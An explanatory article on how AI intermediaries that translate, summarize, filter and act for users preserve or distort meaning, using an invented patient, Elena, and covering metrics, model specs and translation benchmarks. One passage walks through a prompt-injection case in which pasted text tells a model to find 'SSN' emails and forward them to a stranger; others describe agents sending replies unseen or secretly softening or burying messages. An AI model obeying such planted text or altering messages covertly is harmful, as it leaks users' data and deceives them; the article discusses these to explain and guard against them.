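# Faithful AI intermediaries: how AI systems preserve or change meaning when they translate, summarize, filter and act for people

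## What an AI intermediary does and what it can get wrong

An AI intermediary is an AI system that transforms, selects or acts on information passing between a person and a text, another person or a service. Examples include translation apps, email assistants that summarize and sort the inbox, tools that polish drafts, and programs that browse or shop on someone's behalf. The user is the person the system works for, and the source is the text, message or set of items it receives.

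In incoming work, an AI system brings other people's information to the user by translating a letter, summarizing a report, or filtering a hundred messages down to ten. In outgoing work, it conveys the user's wishes to others by rewriting a draft, replying to a message, or booking and buying things. One message can pass through both. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) describes senders who use AI to expand a few bullet points into long prose, and recipients who use AI to shrink it back into bullet points.

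Take an invented case. Elena reads Spanish, and her clinic writes in English. On Tuesday the clinic sends her this email:

> The antibiotic we prescribed on Monday may, in some patients, interact with your blood-pressure tablets. Do not stop either medicine before you have spoken to us. Please call by Friday so that a nurse can check your dose. If you feel faint before then, call the same day. Our entrance has moved to Mill Street.

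Elena's assistant translates the email, summarizes it, ranks it in her inbox, and drafts a reply. An error at any step becomes part of the input to the next.

### Language models, prompts and agents

Most current intermediaries run on a language model, a program that takes in text and uses patterns from a very large body of training text to calculate how likely each possible next fragment is. It selects a fragment, appends it, and repeats. The text it receives, called the prompt, is typically an instruction ("summarize this in two sentences") together with the source. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) write the step from old text to new text as *s*ₜ₊₁ ~ T(*s*ₜ | C), meaning that the new text is a random draw that depends on the old text *s*ₜ and a fixed instruction C. This randomness can affect what the output includes. When Rafi and colleagues ran one interview transcript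 through the same extraction step ten times, with varied randomness settings, a limitation that the speaker had mentioned appeared in only seven of the ten results.

An agent is a system that can perceive its surroundings and act on them by itself. Today's agents are mostly language models with access to tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment service. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that a shopping agent can spend money in ways the user never intended, or leak a home address. Elena can still open the email if her assistant summarizes it badly, but if the assistant sends the clinic a bad reply, the clinic may act on it before she sees it.

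### Three things to be faithful to

An intermediary can be faithful to the words of the source, to what the author meant by them, or to what the user is trying to do. Philosophers of language have long distinguished the first two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes Paul Grice's distinction between sentence-meaning, which belongs to the expression, and speaker-meaning, which belongs to the person who uses it. The user's goal is separate from both, since the author may know nothing about it.

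An intermediary can keep the source's words and still change their meaning. In older pharmacy software, "once a day" came out as "eleven times per day", according to *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels* (2010), a notice on the US patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet. *Once* is the Spanish word for eleven, so a Spanish reader could take a dangerous overdose if the label leaves the English word unchanged. Copying can also change the meaning within one language. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) describes summaries made entirely of sentences lifted from the source, in which a word like "that" ends up referring to the wrong thing. Similarly, if a summary copies only "If you feel faint before then, call the same day" from Elena's email, "then", which meant Friday, no longer refers to anything.

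Fidelity to the words can also hinder the user's goal. Suppose Elena is on a bus and asks whether she has to do anything today. A complete and correct translation leaves her to work that out herself. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) argue that a summary can be fluent, accurate and faithful without meeting the reader's needs. Their example is a paper on mRNA vaccines, from which a biomedical researcher wants the methods and statistics, and a family physician wants the contraindications.

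The author's meaning and the user's goal can conflict. For example, Elena has told the assistant to keep her free of phone calls until her exam on Saturday, but the clinic intends Friday as a deadline. An assistant that follows her instruction literally will hold the clinic's email until the deadline has passed. Whether the clinic's meaning or Elena's goal should take priority depends on the rules about whom the intermediary serves, and on whether Elena would have asked for quiet had she known what was in the email.

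### A text as a set of commitments

A checker can compare two versions of a message by counting the commitments in each. A commitment is something a text binds its author to, including its strength, scope and conditions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Barney tells Betty "I'll feed the cat" and so commits himself to feeding it. Requests carry commitments too. When the clinic asks for a call by Friday, it commits itself to the view that Friday is soon enough. Commitments are useful for this comparison because a checker can do most of it from the text and its context, without guessing at the writer's state of mind.

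The clinic's email contains six commitments:

1. The antibiotic may, in some patients, interact with the blood-pressure tablets.
2. Elena should stop neither medicine before speaking to the clinic.
3. She should call by Friday.
4. A nurse will check her dose when she calls.
5. If she feels faint before Friday, she should call the same day.
6. The entrance has moved to Mill Street.

Now suppose that the assistant condenses the email to this (in Spanish, given here in English):

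> Your antibiotic interacts with your blood-pressure tablets. You may need a different one. Call the clinic by Friday and a nurse will check your dose.

The summary reads well, but much of it is wrong. The table lists the ways an intermediary can fail Elena. Some appear in this summary, and others could occur elsewhere in the chain.

| Failure | What happens | In Elena's case |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A commitment that matters to the user disappears | The summary lacks the advice to stop neither medicine |
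| Addition | The output contains a commitment with no basis in the source | "You may need a different one" |
| Substitution | One piece of content takes the place of another | "Friday" becomes "Monday" |
| Change of strength or scope | A claim becomes more or less certain, or wider or narrower | "May, in some patients, interact" becomes "interacts" |
| Change of slant | Selection, order or tone pushes the reader toward an opinion | "Please call" becomes "the clinic insists on a phone call" |
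| Loss of a side constraint | The system does the task but ignores a standing instruction about how | Elena wants to see every reply before it goes out, and the assistant sends one unseen |
| Replacement of the user's goal | The system pursues a different end from the user's | The assistant answers "Thank you, noted" and marks the email as done, and nobody checks her dose |

Filtering fits the same scheme. An assistant that buries the email under newsletters has in effect omitted all six commitments at once.

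In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted medical consultations in which an interpreter between Spanish and English made deliberate omissions, substitutions and additions. They played the recordings to two AI scribes, products that turn a consultation into a clinical note. When the interpreter left out a ten-day limit on a steroid cream, one of the two notes also lacked it. When the interpreter turned "three months ago" into "more than three months ago", both notes kept the longer period. An omission can also lead to an addition. When a clinician asked about black stools or bright-red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient answered no, and both notes recorded that the patient had denied having black stools.

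Changes in how strongly a claim is stated are easy to miss, because the topic, the names and most of the words stay the same. The instructions for writing lay science summaries in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) include a rule of "hedging fidelity", under which "may be associated with" must not become "causes". Models do tend to lose such hedges. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a short invented news article through chains of one hundred model calls, each instructed to share the important parts with the next. The name of the city survived in every chain, but hedged phrases had a half-life of one step. In a companion experiment, heavily hedged texts became more confident and overconfident ones became less so. In medicine, a lost qualifier can lead to a misdiagnosis, and *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* gives the difference between "intermittent" and "constant" as an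 example.

Slant is harder to trace to a single sentence. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had several models summarize the same company reports, and found that some summaries led to more pessimistic investment judgments and others to more optimistic ones. A system has a directional bias if it pushes many different texts toward the same opinion.

Lost side constraints and replaced goals arise mainly when the intermediary acts for the user. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that is asked to fix a programming bug and might overlook the requirement that the fix work with older versions, or remove unrelated functions. Comparing texts will not catch such failures unless the checker also has the user's instructions and a record of what the agent did.

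### Support and coverage

Two fractions capture a good part of the table. Support is the share of the output's commitments that the source backs, and coverage is the share of the source's relevant commitments that reach the output:

Support = output commitments that the source backs ÷ all output commitments

Coverage = relevant source commitments that appear in the output ÷ all relevant source commitments

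Elena's summary contains four commitments: the drugs interact, she may need a different antibiotic, she should call by Friday, and a nurse will check her dose. The email supports the last two, so support is 2/4, or 50%. The email contains six commitments, and all but the one about the new entrance matter to someone who is going to phone. The summary includes two of those five, so coverage is 2/5, or 40%.

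Both numbers depend on how strictly one counts. A lenient checker who accepts "interacts" as a fair rendering of "may, in some patients, interact" gets 75% and 60% for the same summary. Published guidelines differ on how strict to be. The evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) requires the source to directly support or trivially entail every factual claim in a sentence, and requires evaluators to reject the sentence when in doubt. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allow a sentence to drop details or use broader terms, provided that the original information survives. In a small preliminary test, Rafi and colleagues saw "94.3% accuracy" become "high accuracy", a change that a checker could justifiably accept or reject.

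A summary's score also depends on whether sentences or facts are counted. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) scores faithfulness as the share of sentences that are error-free, and completeness as the share of key facts that are present. In its worked example, one of three sentences is correct (33%) and three of four key facts are present (75%). Elena's summary would also score 33% by sentences, but 50% by commitments, because its one error-free sentence contains two of the four commitments. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) counts single facts and keeps only those that bear on the question, which is close to what "relevant" means in the definition of coverage. It also penalizes contradiction by multiplying the supported share by one minus the contradicted share. If Elena's summary gave Monday instead of Friday, its supported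 share would drop to 25%, and its score under this formula would be about 19%.

### What a summary can afford to lose

A summary should not be expected to cover everything in the original. There are far more possible sixty-word emails than twenty-word summaries, so some different emails must share the same summary, and a person who reads only the summary cannot tell which of them the clinic sent. Support and coverage do not help much in deciding what to leave out, because they give every commitment the same weight.

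A better test is whether the user would act differently after reading the source. Suppose a summary of Elena's email keeps every relevant point except the advice not to stop either medicine. It has 100% support and 80% coverage, but it may well lead a worried patient to stop her tablets that night. Another summary might read, "Keep taking both medicines and call the clinic by Friday before changing anything; if you feel faint, call the same day." Its coverage is only 60%, because it leaves out the interaction and the nurse, but Elena would do the same things as if she had read the email.

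Lee and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. A decision model reads a company report and judges it bearish, neutral or bullish, then does the same with a condensed version. The flip rate over *N* reports is

Flip = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[decision from summary ≠ decision from source]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree. On sections of quarterly filings, condensed to about 4% of their length by GPT-5.4-mini with a plain instruction, 31.5% of decisions flipped. Some of that is noise, because a decision model can change its answer on rereading the same text. The researchers measured this too, and rereading the full source flipped only 7.0%.

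They then checked what the summaries had left out. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries, which mostly kept the headline results. When they added the missing context back to summaries that had flipped a decision, 37% of those decisions returned to the original, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. This suggests the missing context was part of the cause, though the repaired summaries exceeded the experiment's length limit. Models made the decisions, not investors, so the experiment doesn't show how often a person would have been misled.

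The decision test cannot replace checking that the source supports each claim. If an AI invented the sentence "The clinic will close your file unless you call by Friday," Elena would still call on time. The test also covers only the immediate decision. Elena might call the clinic as she should and then tell a pharmacist next month that the two drugs definitely interact.

### Fidelity and truth

Suppose the clinic mixed up two patients, and Elena has never taken blood-pressure tablets. A perfect translation of the email would have 100% support and 100% coverage but still be false, because fidelity measures whether the output matches its source, not whether it matches the world.

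Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made this distinction early in the study of neural summarizers, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They separated intrinsic errors, which distort material from the source, from extrinsic additions, which the source lacks. Extrinsic material can be true. One model correctly added the year 2016 to a summary about a London mayoral election, though the article did not give it. The researchers accepted such additions when they fit both the document and sound background knowledge, but over 90% of the extrinsic material they found was wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, so the figure does not describe current ones. But even true additions create a problem of attribution. If Elena's assistant adds a correct warning from the package leaflet to the translated email, she will believe that her clinic gave it. The assistant can avoid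 this by putting the warning next to the translation and marking it as the assistant's own.

When information passes through several intermediaries, it may not be obvious which source the final output should match. In one consultation that Rabotin and colleagues scripted, the clinician advised two painkiller tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both AI scribes correctly recorded the clinician's advice, but neither noted that the patient had been told something different.

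## Whose meaning and whose goals the intermediary should serve

In a real clinic, the patient in the painkiller consultation would have gone home believing she could take two tablets every four hours. Neither AI scribe had the job of warning her or the clinician that the interpreter had changed the interval.

Human interpreters have long disagreed about whether such warnings are part of the job. On the conduit view, an intermediary passes on everything and adds nothing. On the advocate view, it may also clear up misunderstandings or intervene on behalf of someone at risk. The fiduciary view, which comes from law, is that an assistant owes loyalty to the person it works for, as a lawyer or trustee does.

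### What interpreters' codes require

The US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care published standards of practice in 2005 that begin with the conduit rule. An interpreter must render every message without adding, dropping or replacing anything, even if a remark seems repetitive, irrelevant or rude. The National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators asks court interpreters to keep a witness's hedges, false starts and repetitions, because a jury may use them to judge how sure the witness is.

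The conduit rule leaves the speaker and the listener in charge of their own conversation, because the interpreter does not decide what either of them ought to hear. It is also fairly easy to audit, since anyone who knows both languages can compare the two versions. But it suits translation much better than other intermediary tasks. A summary has to leave things out, and an inbox filter has to put some messages ahead of others, so a rule against omission can't apply to either.

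OpenAI (2025) set a similar rule in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A model that translates, annotates or reformats a text should change nothing that the user or developer did not ask it to change. In one example, someone asks the model only to add type labels to a short program that should find the smallest number in a list but wrongly returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. The model should leave the bug unfixed. It should mention the bug in a chat, but add no comment if another program will read the output.

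Whether Elena gets a warning about a dangerous mistake in her clinic's email may therefore depend on how the developer built the app. If the app requests "just the translation" and pastes the result into her inbox, a model that detects the mistake has nowhere to put a note.

The health-care council lets interpreters speak for themselves in some situations. Under its standards, they should point out serious cultural misunderstandings, such as when a clinician prescribes pills to a patient who is fasting for religious reasons. Its code of ethics goes further and allows advocacy, meaning action on the patient's behalf, when the patient's health, well-being or dignity is at risk. The interpreter should first think the situation through and try less intrusive steps. Court interpreters have no such permission and must stay neutral.

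The difference between the two settings makes sense. A clinician and a patient both want the patient to get well, so an interpreter who steps in for the patient usually helps both. In court the parties want opposite things, so an interpreter who helps one harms the other.

Clarifying is also much safer than advocating. An interpreter who tells the clinician "I think she understood four hours" leaves the decision with the people concerned, and an AI scribe could do the same with one line in the note. An advocate has to judge what is good for someone and may judge badly. An interpreter who softens a grim diagnosis, for example, probably believes she is helping. A human interpreter who makes this mistake affects one appointment, but a model may repeat it for every user with a similar message.

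### Loyalty to the user

In law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The agent may not take a secret commission from the other side or secretly work for both. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin argued that online companies owe comparable duties to the people whose data they hold, and called such companies "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from the conduct that a duty to users would forbid.

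Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* describes what loyalty could mean for an AI agent. Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab plan an agent that serves the user's interests "first and foremost". In their scenario, a customer's dishwasher breaks. The agent finds well-rated replacements and orders one. When the new dishwasher smells musty, the agent complains to the manufacturer, checks the return policy, and sends the machine back.

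It is fairly clear what loyalty requires in all of these tasks. The first versions focus on transactions that go as planned and leave out negotiation and dealings among several agents. The scenario also begins with Consumer Reports' own product tests. Those may be an excellent place to start, but an agent loyal only to the customer would have to consider whether someone else's tests were better.

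Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services*, suggest asking who benefits from a system, who ought to benefit, and who controls the conditions of its success. They also ask who speaks for people who are harmed by the system but have no part in it. The fiduciary view is clear about who ought to benefit but offers much less to those outsiders. If Elena's agent books the last three nurse appointments so that she can choose among them later, it helps her but keeps two other patients from booking.

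Serving a person's interests can also conflict with doing what they ask. In one example from the October 2025 Model Spec, a user who is sick of missing promotions asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. The user has previously told the model about saving for a home. OpenAI counts simply writing a good letter as a violation, and says the model should first point out that quitting could delay the down payment, and suggest other paths. Some users would be grateful for this, and others would feel lectured. A human adviser who knew the user well could guess how they would react, but a model with a few remembered facts may not be able to.

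### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The new edition is based on five values, and OpenAI calls one of them, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation. The other four are minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people decide and act for themselves, and taking care over the work and the people it affects.

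The person an intermediary should serve is not always its user. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition of the spec with the old one and found this ranking essentially unchanged. Under this ranking, if Elena uses an assistant that her insurer built, the insurer's instructions outrank hers.

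In the 2025 edition, text that the model merely reads, such as quoted passages, web pages and tool results, has no authority unless someone with authority grants it. For example, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email summarizing it. A postscript in the pasted text contains an instruction to search the user's mail for "SSN" and forward the results to a stranger. If the model obeyed, this would be a prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in a page or message as an instruction. The model should write the summary, forward nothing, and ask whether the user meant to include the postscript's request.

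The new edition also discusses at length how to obey both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rejects purely literal obedience, but also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out information that the user has overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose as a choice the user has already made.

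This is enough to settle the conflict between Elena's wish for no phone calls before her exam and the clinic's Friday deadline. The assistant should show her a short message saying that the clinic has set a deadline before her exam, and let her choose what to do. One message would barely disturb the quiet she asked for. The assistant should not call the clinic for her or assume that she would make an exception.

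Other rules concern what the model remembers about people. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a preference the model inferred must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, and the model should not turn a one-time request into a standing preference. Information that suits a private answer may not belong in a message to others. For example, if a user once mentioned that she was pregnant, the model must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues.

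How the five values trade off is less clear. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, several principles support the same answer, so neither the model nor the reader can learn from them what to do in hard cases. This is a serious weakness because the document relies on examples to explain its principles. The rules also describe only intended behavior, and KIberblick notes that OpenAI acknowledges its production models do not yet fully follow them.

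Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment. By default, it gives more trust to operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, than to users. Operators may narrow or adjust what Claude does, but they may not turn it against the basic interests of the users it is talking to. The constitution also covers people whom Claude deals with but does not work for, such as the other party when Claude translates for someone. Claude should treat these people's instructions as information. In a negotiation, it should still be honest and considerate toward the other party, without representing their side. The constitution leaves Claude to judge how considerate to be when that would work against the user's interests.

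### An insult in a translated message

Suppose Elena's landlord writes to her in English, calls her a lazy cow, and says the rent is due on the first. The translation should keep the insult, because the landlord's hostility is part of his message and Elena may need to know about it when she decides how to answer or whether to complain. A word-for-word translation would change the insult's meaning, since calling a woman a cow in Spanish mostly suggests that she is fat. The model needs a Spanish insult of similar force, or a milder phrase with a note.

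The same applies to Elena's furious reply. The model can remark that she might regret it, which is close to an example in the new Model Spec, and then translate what she decides to send. If it softened her words without telling her, she would believe she had protested to the landlord, who would think she hadn't. A model may refuse to help a user threaten someone, but a user who has received a threat needs an accurate translation to protect herself.

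An insult has no exact translation. The same word can be abuse from a landlord and affection from an old friend, so a translation based on a single message is a guess. That is a better reason to add a note about the uncertainty than to make the translation polite. People who would rather not read abuse can ask the assistant to remove it, and the assistant should then show that something is missing.

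### A false claim in a summarized article

Suppose Elena asks for a summary of an article claiming that grapefruit juice cures high blood pressure. There is no good evidence that it does, and it can interact dangerously with some blood-pressure tablets. The October 2025 Model Spec seems to give conflicting instructions here, since the model should not make unrequested changes to a text but should also make sure that its factual claims are correct. Attributing the claim to the article resolves most of the conflict, because "The article claims that grapefruit juice cures high blood pressure" is both true and a faithful summary.

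The sentence may still be harmful on its own. Because Elena takes such tablets, the assistant should add a separate note that the claim is wrong and that she should ask her pharmacist about grapefruit. It should not delete the claim or correct it inside the summary, because then she could not tell what the article argued. For a trivial error, such as a wrong date that affects nothing she will do, the summary is probably better without a note.

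A model that corrects a claim may itself be wrong. An article can report something that happened after the model's training ended, and a model that relies on its memory may "correct" a true story. Corrections also give the model's developer some influence over what millions of readers regard as false, which matters more for a disputed political claim than for one about grapefruit juice. A note that gives its evidence reduces both problems because readers can check it. A model whose only evidence is that the claim seems unusual should look for more or leave the attributed claim uncorrected.

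### An ambiguous instruction

Elena has two appointments on Thursday and tells her assistant to "cancel Thursday's appointment". The assistant could pick the likelier one or ask. A simple rule compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of the question:

Ask if *p* × *L* > *q*

where *p* is the chance of misreading the instruction, *L* is the cost of acting on the wrong reading, and *q* is the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose the likelier guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a wrong cancellation would take an hour to repair. The expected cost is 18 minutes, far more than the ten seconds that a question takes. If Elena had asked the assistant to move an email to one of two similar folders, and a mistake took ten seconds to fix, the expected cost would be three seconds, and the assistant should just move it.

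OpenAI's examples fit this rule. In one that KIberblick describes, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. In a 2025 example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI wants the model to show a list before unsubscribing and to offer to archive the emails instead, so that the user can recover them. Archiving lowers *L*, which is often better than asking another question.

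The rule has two weak points. First, the model has to estimate *p* itself, so it won't ask when it confidently misunderstands an instruction. Second, *q* grows with use. OpenAI warned in 2025 that too many confirmations could get people used to approving everything, at which point asking no longer protects them.

Sometimes the intermediary has no one to ask. Under the 2025 edition, models whose output goes to another program should proceed despite some ambiguity, but agents should be cautious about actions they cannot undo. Both rules apply to an assistant that cleans the inbox overnight. It should probably take the actions it can undo and leave the rest until morning.

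### A negotiation in which both sides rely on the AI

Elena and her landlord now negotiate the rent through one assistant that translates for both. She has told it privately that she would pay up to 900 euros, and her opening offer is 800.

The conduit view works well if the assistant only translates. The assistant renders each message exactly, keeps her limit to itself, and advises neither side. It should also translate her claim that she has another apartment lined up, even if it suspects that she doesn't, because the claim is hers and the landlord knows who is making it. But it should not invent such a lie itself, even if its user would benefit.

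The fiduciary view becomes hard to apply when either side asks for advice, because an assistant loyal to Elena should push for 800 and one loyal to the landlord should push for 900 or more. The law sometimes lets an agent act for both parties if both know and agree, but in practice the agent then has to give up most of its advocacy. An AI intermediary could likewise tell both sides that it serves both, and decline to recommend a price to either. If they want advice, each should use a separate assistant that cannot see the other's conversation.

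Neutrality of this sort is not always fair. The landlord may have negotiated fifty leases and Elena only one, so she is worse off if the assistant advises neither of them. That is a good reason to let her get advice elsewhere, but the shared assistant should not help her secretly. The landlord has trusted it too, and neither side could rely on it if they knew it might decide who deserved help.

Even if each side has its own assistant, both assistants may run on the same model, in which case one company's training shapes what each side hears about a fair rent. The proposals for loyal agents offer little guidance on this, since Consumer Reports has left negotiation and dealings among multiple agents for later work.

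### An operator with something to sell

OpenAI's 2025 rules bar its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. For example, if a user on the free plan has little money and is wondering about upgrading, the model should explain that the free plan may well be enough. The rules give more freedom to businesses that build on OpenAI's models. A store called Acme may tell its assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers to Acme's products. If a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant should decline and offer to describe something similar from Acme.

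This is reasonable for a store's own assistant, because customers know that a shop wants to sell its own goods. It would be unreasonable for Elena's email assistant, because if a pharmacy chain paid the operator to rank the chain's coupons above the clinic's message, she would have no reason to suspect it and might miss the deadline. So an operator's right to favor itself should depend on whether the user can tell that it is doing so. The assistant can follow an instruction to stay on a topic if it tells the user what it cannot help with. It should refuse an instruction to misreport a source, hide a safety warning, or claim that no cheaper option exists when it has information about one.

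OpenAI defends its broad trust in developers by arguing that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. This holds only if users can notice the restrictions and leave, but OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that users may be unaware of the developer's instructions. A customer can see that a store's assistant refuses to discuss rivals, but she cannot see which messages an inbox assistant has buried, so competition gives the inbox assistant's operator little reason to stop burying them.

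Operators don't need hidden ranking, even if, as they can argue, free assistants need income and publishing every instruction would expose legitimate business secrets. An operator can label a paid placement without revealing its other instructions, and let Elena turn such placements off or pay for a version without them.

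## Translation between languages

Even an assistant that only translates, and follows the conduit rule as strictly as a court interpreter, has to make choices about meaning, because languages differ in what a speaker must specify. English uses the same "you" for a child, a judge or a whole family, while Spanish has several forms, so a translator has to decide who "you" refers to.

### How a language model fills the gaps

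A model writes a translation fragment by fragment and settles such questions as it goes, using any context it has, such as earlier messages. Suppose the clinic tells Elena, "You should rest." The Spanish could begin with *debes* (one person, informal), *debe* (one person, formal) or *deben* (several people). If the model gives these probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, it will usually write *debe*, and the finished sentence won't show that the English left the choice open. Later verbs tend to match the first, so one guess can make a whole letter formal or informal.

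Some systems write several drafts. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had models translate each text and then revise the result seven times. A judge model compared the eight versions in pairs, and the system kept the one with the best record. Extra drafts can remove misreadings and clumsy phrases, but can't reveal whether the clinic was writing to Elena alone or to her and her husband.

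These invented examples show the most common decisions and how each can go wrong:

| Decision | Source | Faulty translation | What the reader understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | "I'm worried about the dose" (a woman writing) | *Estoy preocupado por la dosis* | "I'm worried about the dose" (a man writing) |
| Missing pronoun | *Toma warfarina* (Elena, about her mother) | "He takes warfarin" | A man takes the drug |
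| Politeness | "Can you help me?" (to a judge) | *¿Puedes ayudarme?* | The same question, as if to a friend |
| One "you" or several | "You need a blood test" (to a couple) | *Necesita un análisis de sangre* | Only one of them needs a test |
| Idiom | "You're out of the woods" | *Está fuera del bosque* | "You are outside the forest" |
| Name | "Ask for Grace at the desk" | *Pida gracia en recepción* | "Ask for mercy at reception" |
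| Unit | "Call if your temperature is above 101" | *Llame si su temperatura supera los 101 grados* | A fever of 101 degrees Celsius |
| Negation | "Do not take it with milk" | *Tómelo con leche* | "Take it with milk" |

In the first four rows, the sentence alone doesn't contain the information needed to translate it. A better model can look for that information in the context, choose a neutral wording, or ask. The last four rows are mistakes, because a competent reader of the English would know what it meant. Negation can belong to either group. "Don't stop the tablets because you feel better" normally means that feeling better is no reason to stop. Spanish marks that reading with a different verb form (*se sienta* instead of *se siente*), so changing one letter can turn the advice into a claim that the patient already feels better.

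When the source text doesn't indicate a person's gender, models tend to use masculine forms. One test in the 2025 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) used 1,000 English product reviews written in the first person. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that most systems used masculine forms for the writer in Russian and Serbian, and that no system favored feminine forms overall. Seven systems per language used the two roughly equally overall, but even those favored masculine forms for some kinds of product and feminine forms for others.

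Models are easier to train to handle politeness and idiom. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports that human evaluators at the AI company Cohere found that early versions of a translation model struggled with tone, formality and idioms. The developers collected social texts in eight languages that mark formality, labeled each as formal, informal or neither, and translated them into English. They then trained the model to reproduce the original from the English and the label. This teaches a model to follow an instruction such as "use the formal *you*", but someone still has to give the instruction.

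### Scoring a translation by its errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a method in which professional translators mark each error in a translation, assign it a category, and rate it as major or minor. The categories include accuracy (mistranslations, omissions, additions), fluency (grammar, spelling, punctuation), terminology and style. A formula then turns the marks into a penalty. In the weighting that Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google proposed in 2021, which became common at WMT, it is

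Penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

with a separate charge of 25 for a passage that isn't a translation of the source at all.

Consider two translations of the instruction "Do not take more than two tablets in 24 hours. Drink plenty of water." Translation A, put back into English, reads "Take more than two tablets in 24 hours. Drink plenty of water." It has one major accuracy error, so its penalty is 5. Translation B has the right meaning, but it misspells "tablets", uses a wrong article, switches to the informal "you", puts two words in an odd order, and picks an unnatural word for "plenty". At one point each, these five minor errors also give a penalty of 5. A sixth minor error would rank B below A, even though A could poison someone.

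Averaging also hides dangerous errors. If a leaflet has 50 passages and one reversed negation, its mean penalty is 5/50, or 0.1 per passage, the same as for a leaflet with one misplaced comma in every passage. The formula is reasonable for ranking systems over thousands of sentences, because systems that make more dangerous errors often make more clumsy ones too. A hospital would learn more from the share of leaflets that contain at least one dangerous error.

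In a later method, error span annotation (ESA), raters mark errors and their severity without categorizing them, then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) found this 32% faster than MQM, with better agreement between raters. A rater using ESA can give Translation A 5 points and Translation B 80, but the method doesn't require such a gap, since the scale measures quality rather than harm.

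Human scores also vary widely. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between English and Chinese. Their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points out of 100. Rankings also depend on the scoring method. When *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared eight sets of translations under several methods, the human translation, Claude 3.5 or a system called Dubformer came first, depending on the method. A lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

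### What the WMT competitions found

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year on new texts. In 2025 it covered 30 language pairs and 60 systems, and people judged up to about 20 entries in each of 16 pairs. The organizers deliberately chose difficult texts: opinion articles, social media threads, amateur fiction and automatic transcripts of speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first or tied for first among the machine systems in 14 of the 16 pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that had them.

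| English into | Best machine system | Its score | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | Algharb | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
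| Maasai | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Beating these human translations is less impressive than it sounds, because professionals wrote them without the editing that a published novel or a sworn document gets. SlatorPod's *AI Translation State of the Art with Tom Kocmi and Alon Lavie* adds that the translators worked under fatigue and time pressure. A researcher who re-examined part of the Serbian results also found that raters had left nonexistent words unmarked and had marked correct passages as wrong. Gemini still beat the human translation in her own scoring.

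Different raters scored different rows, so the scores don't show that Bhojpuri is easier than Japanese. The Maasai result is still hard to dismiss, because Kocmi and colleagues call the machine output largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. But the human translation also scored below 10, and the Maasai raters agreed with one another less than any other group did, so the translators or the raters may be part of the problem.

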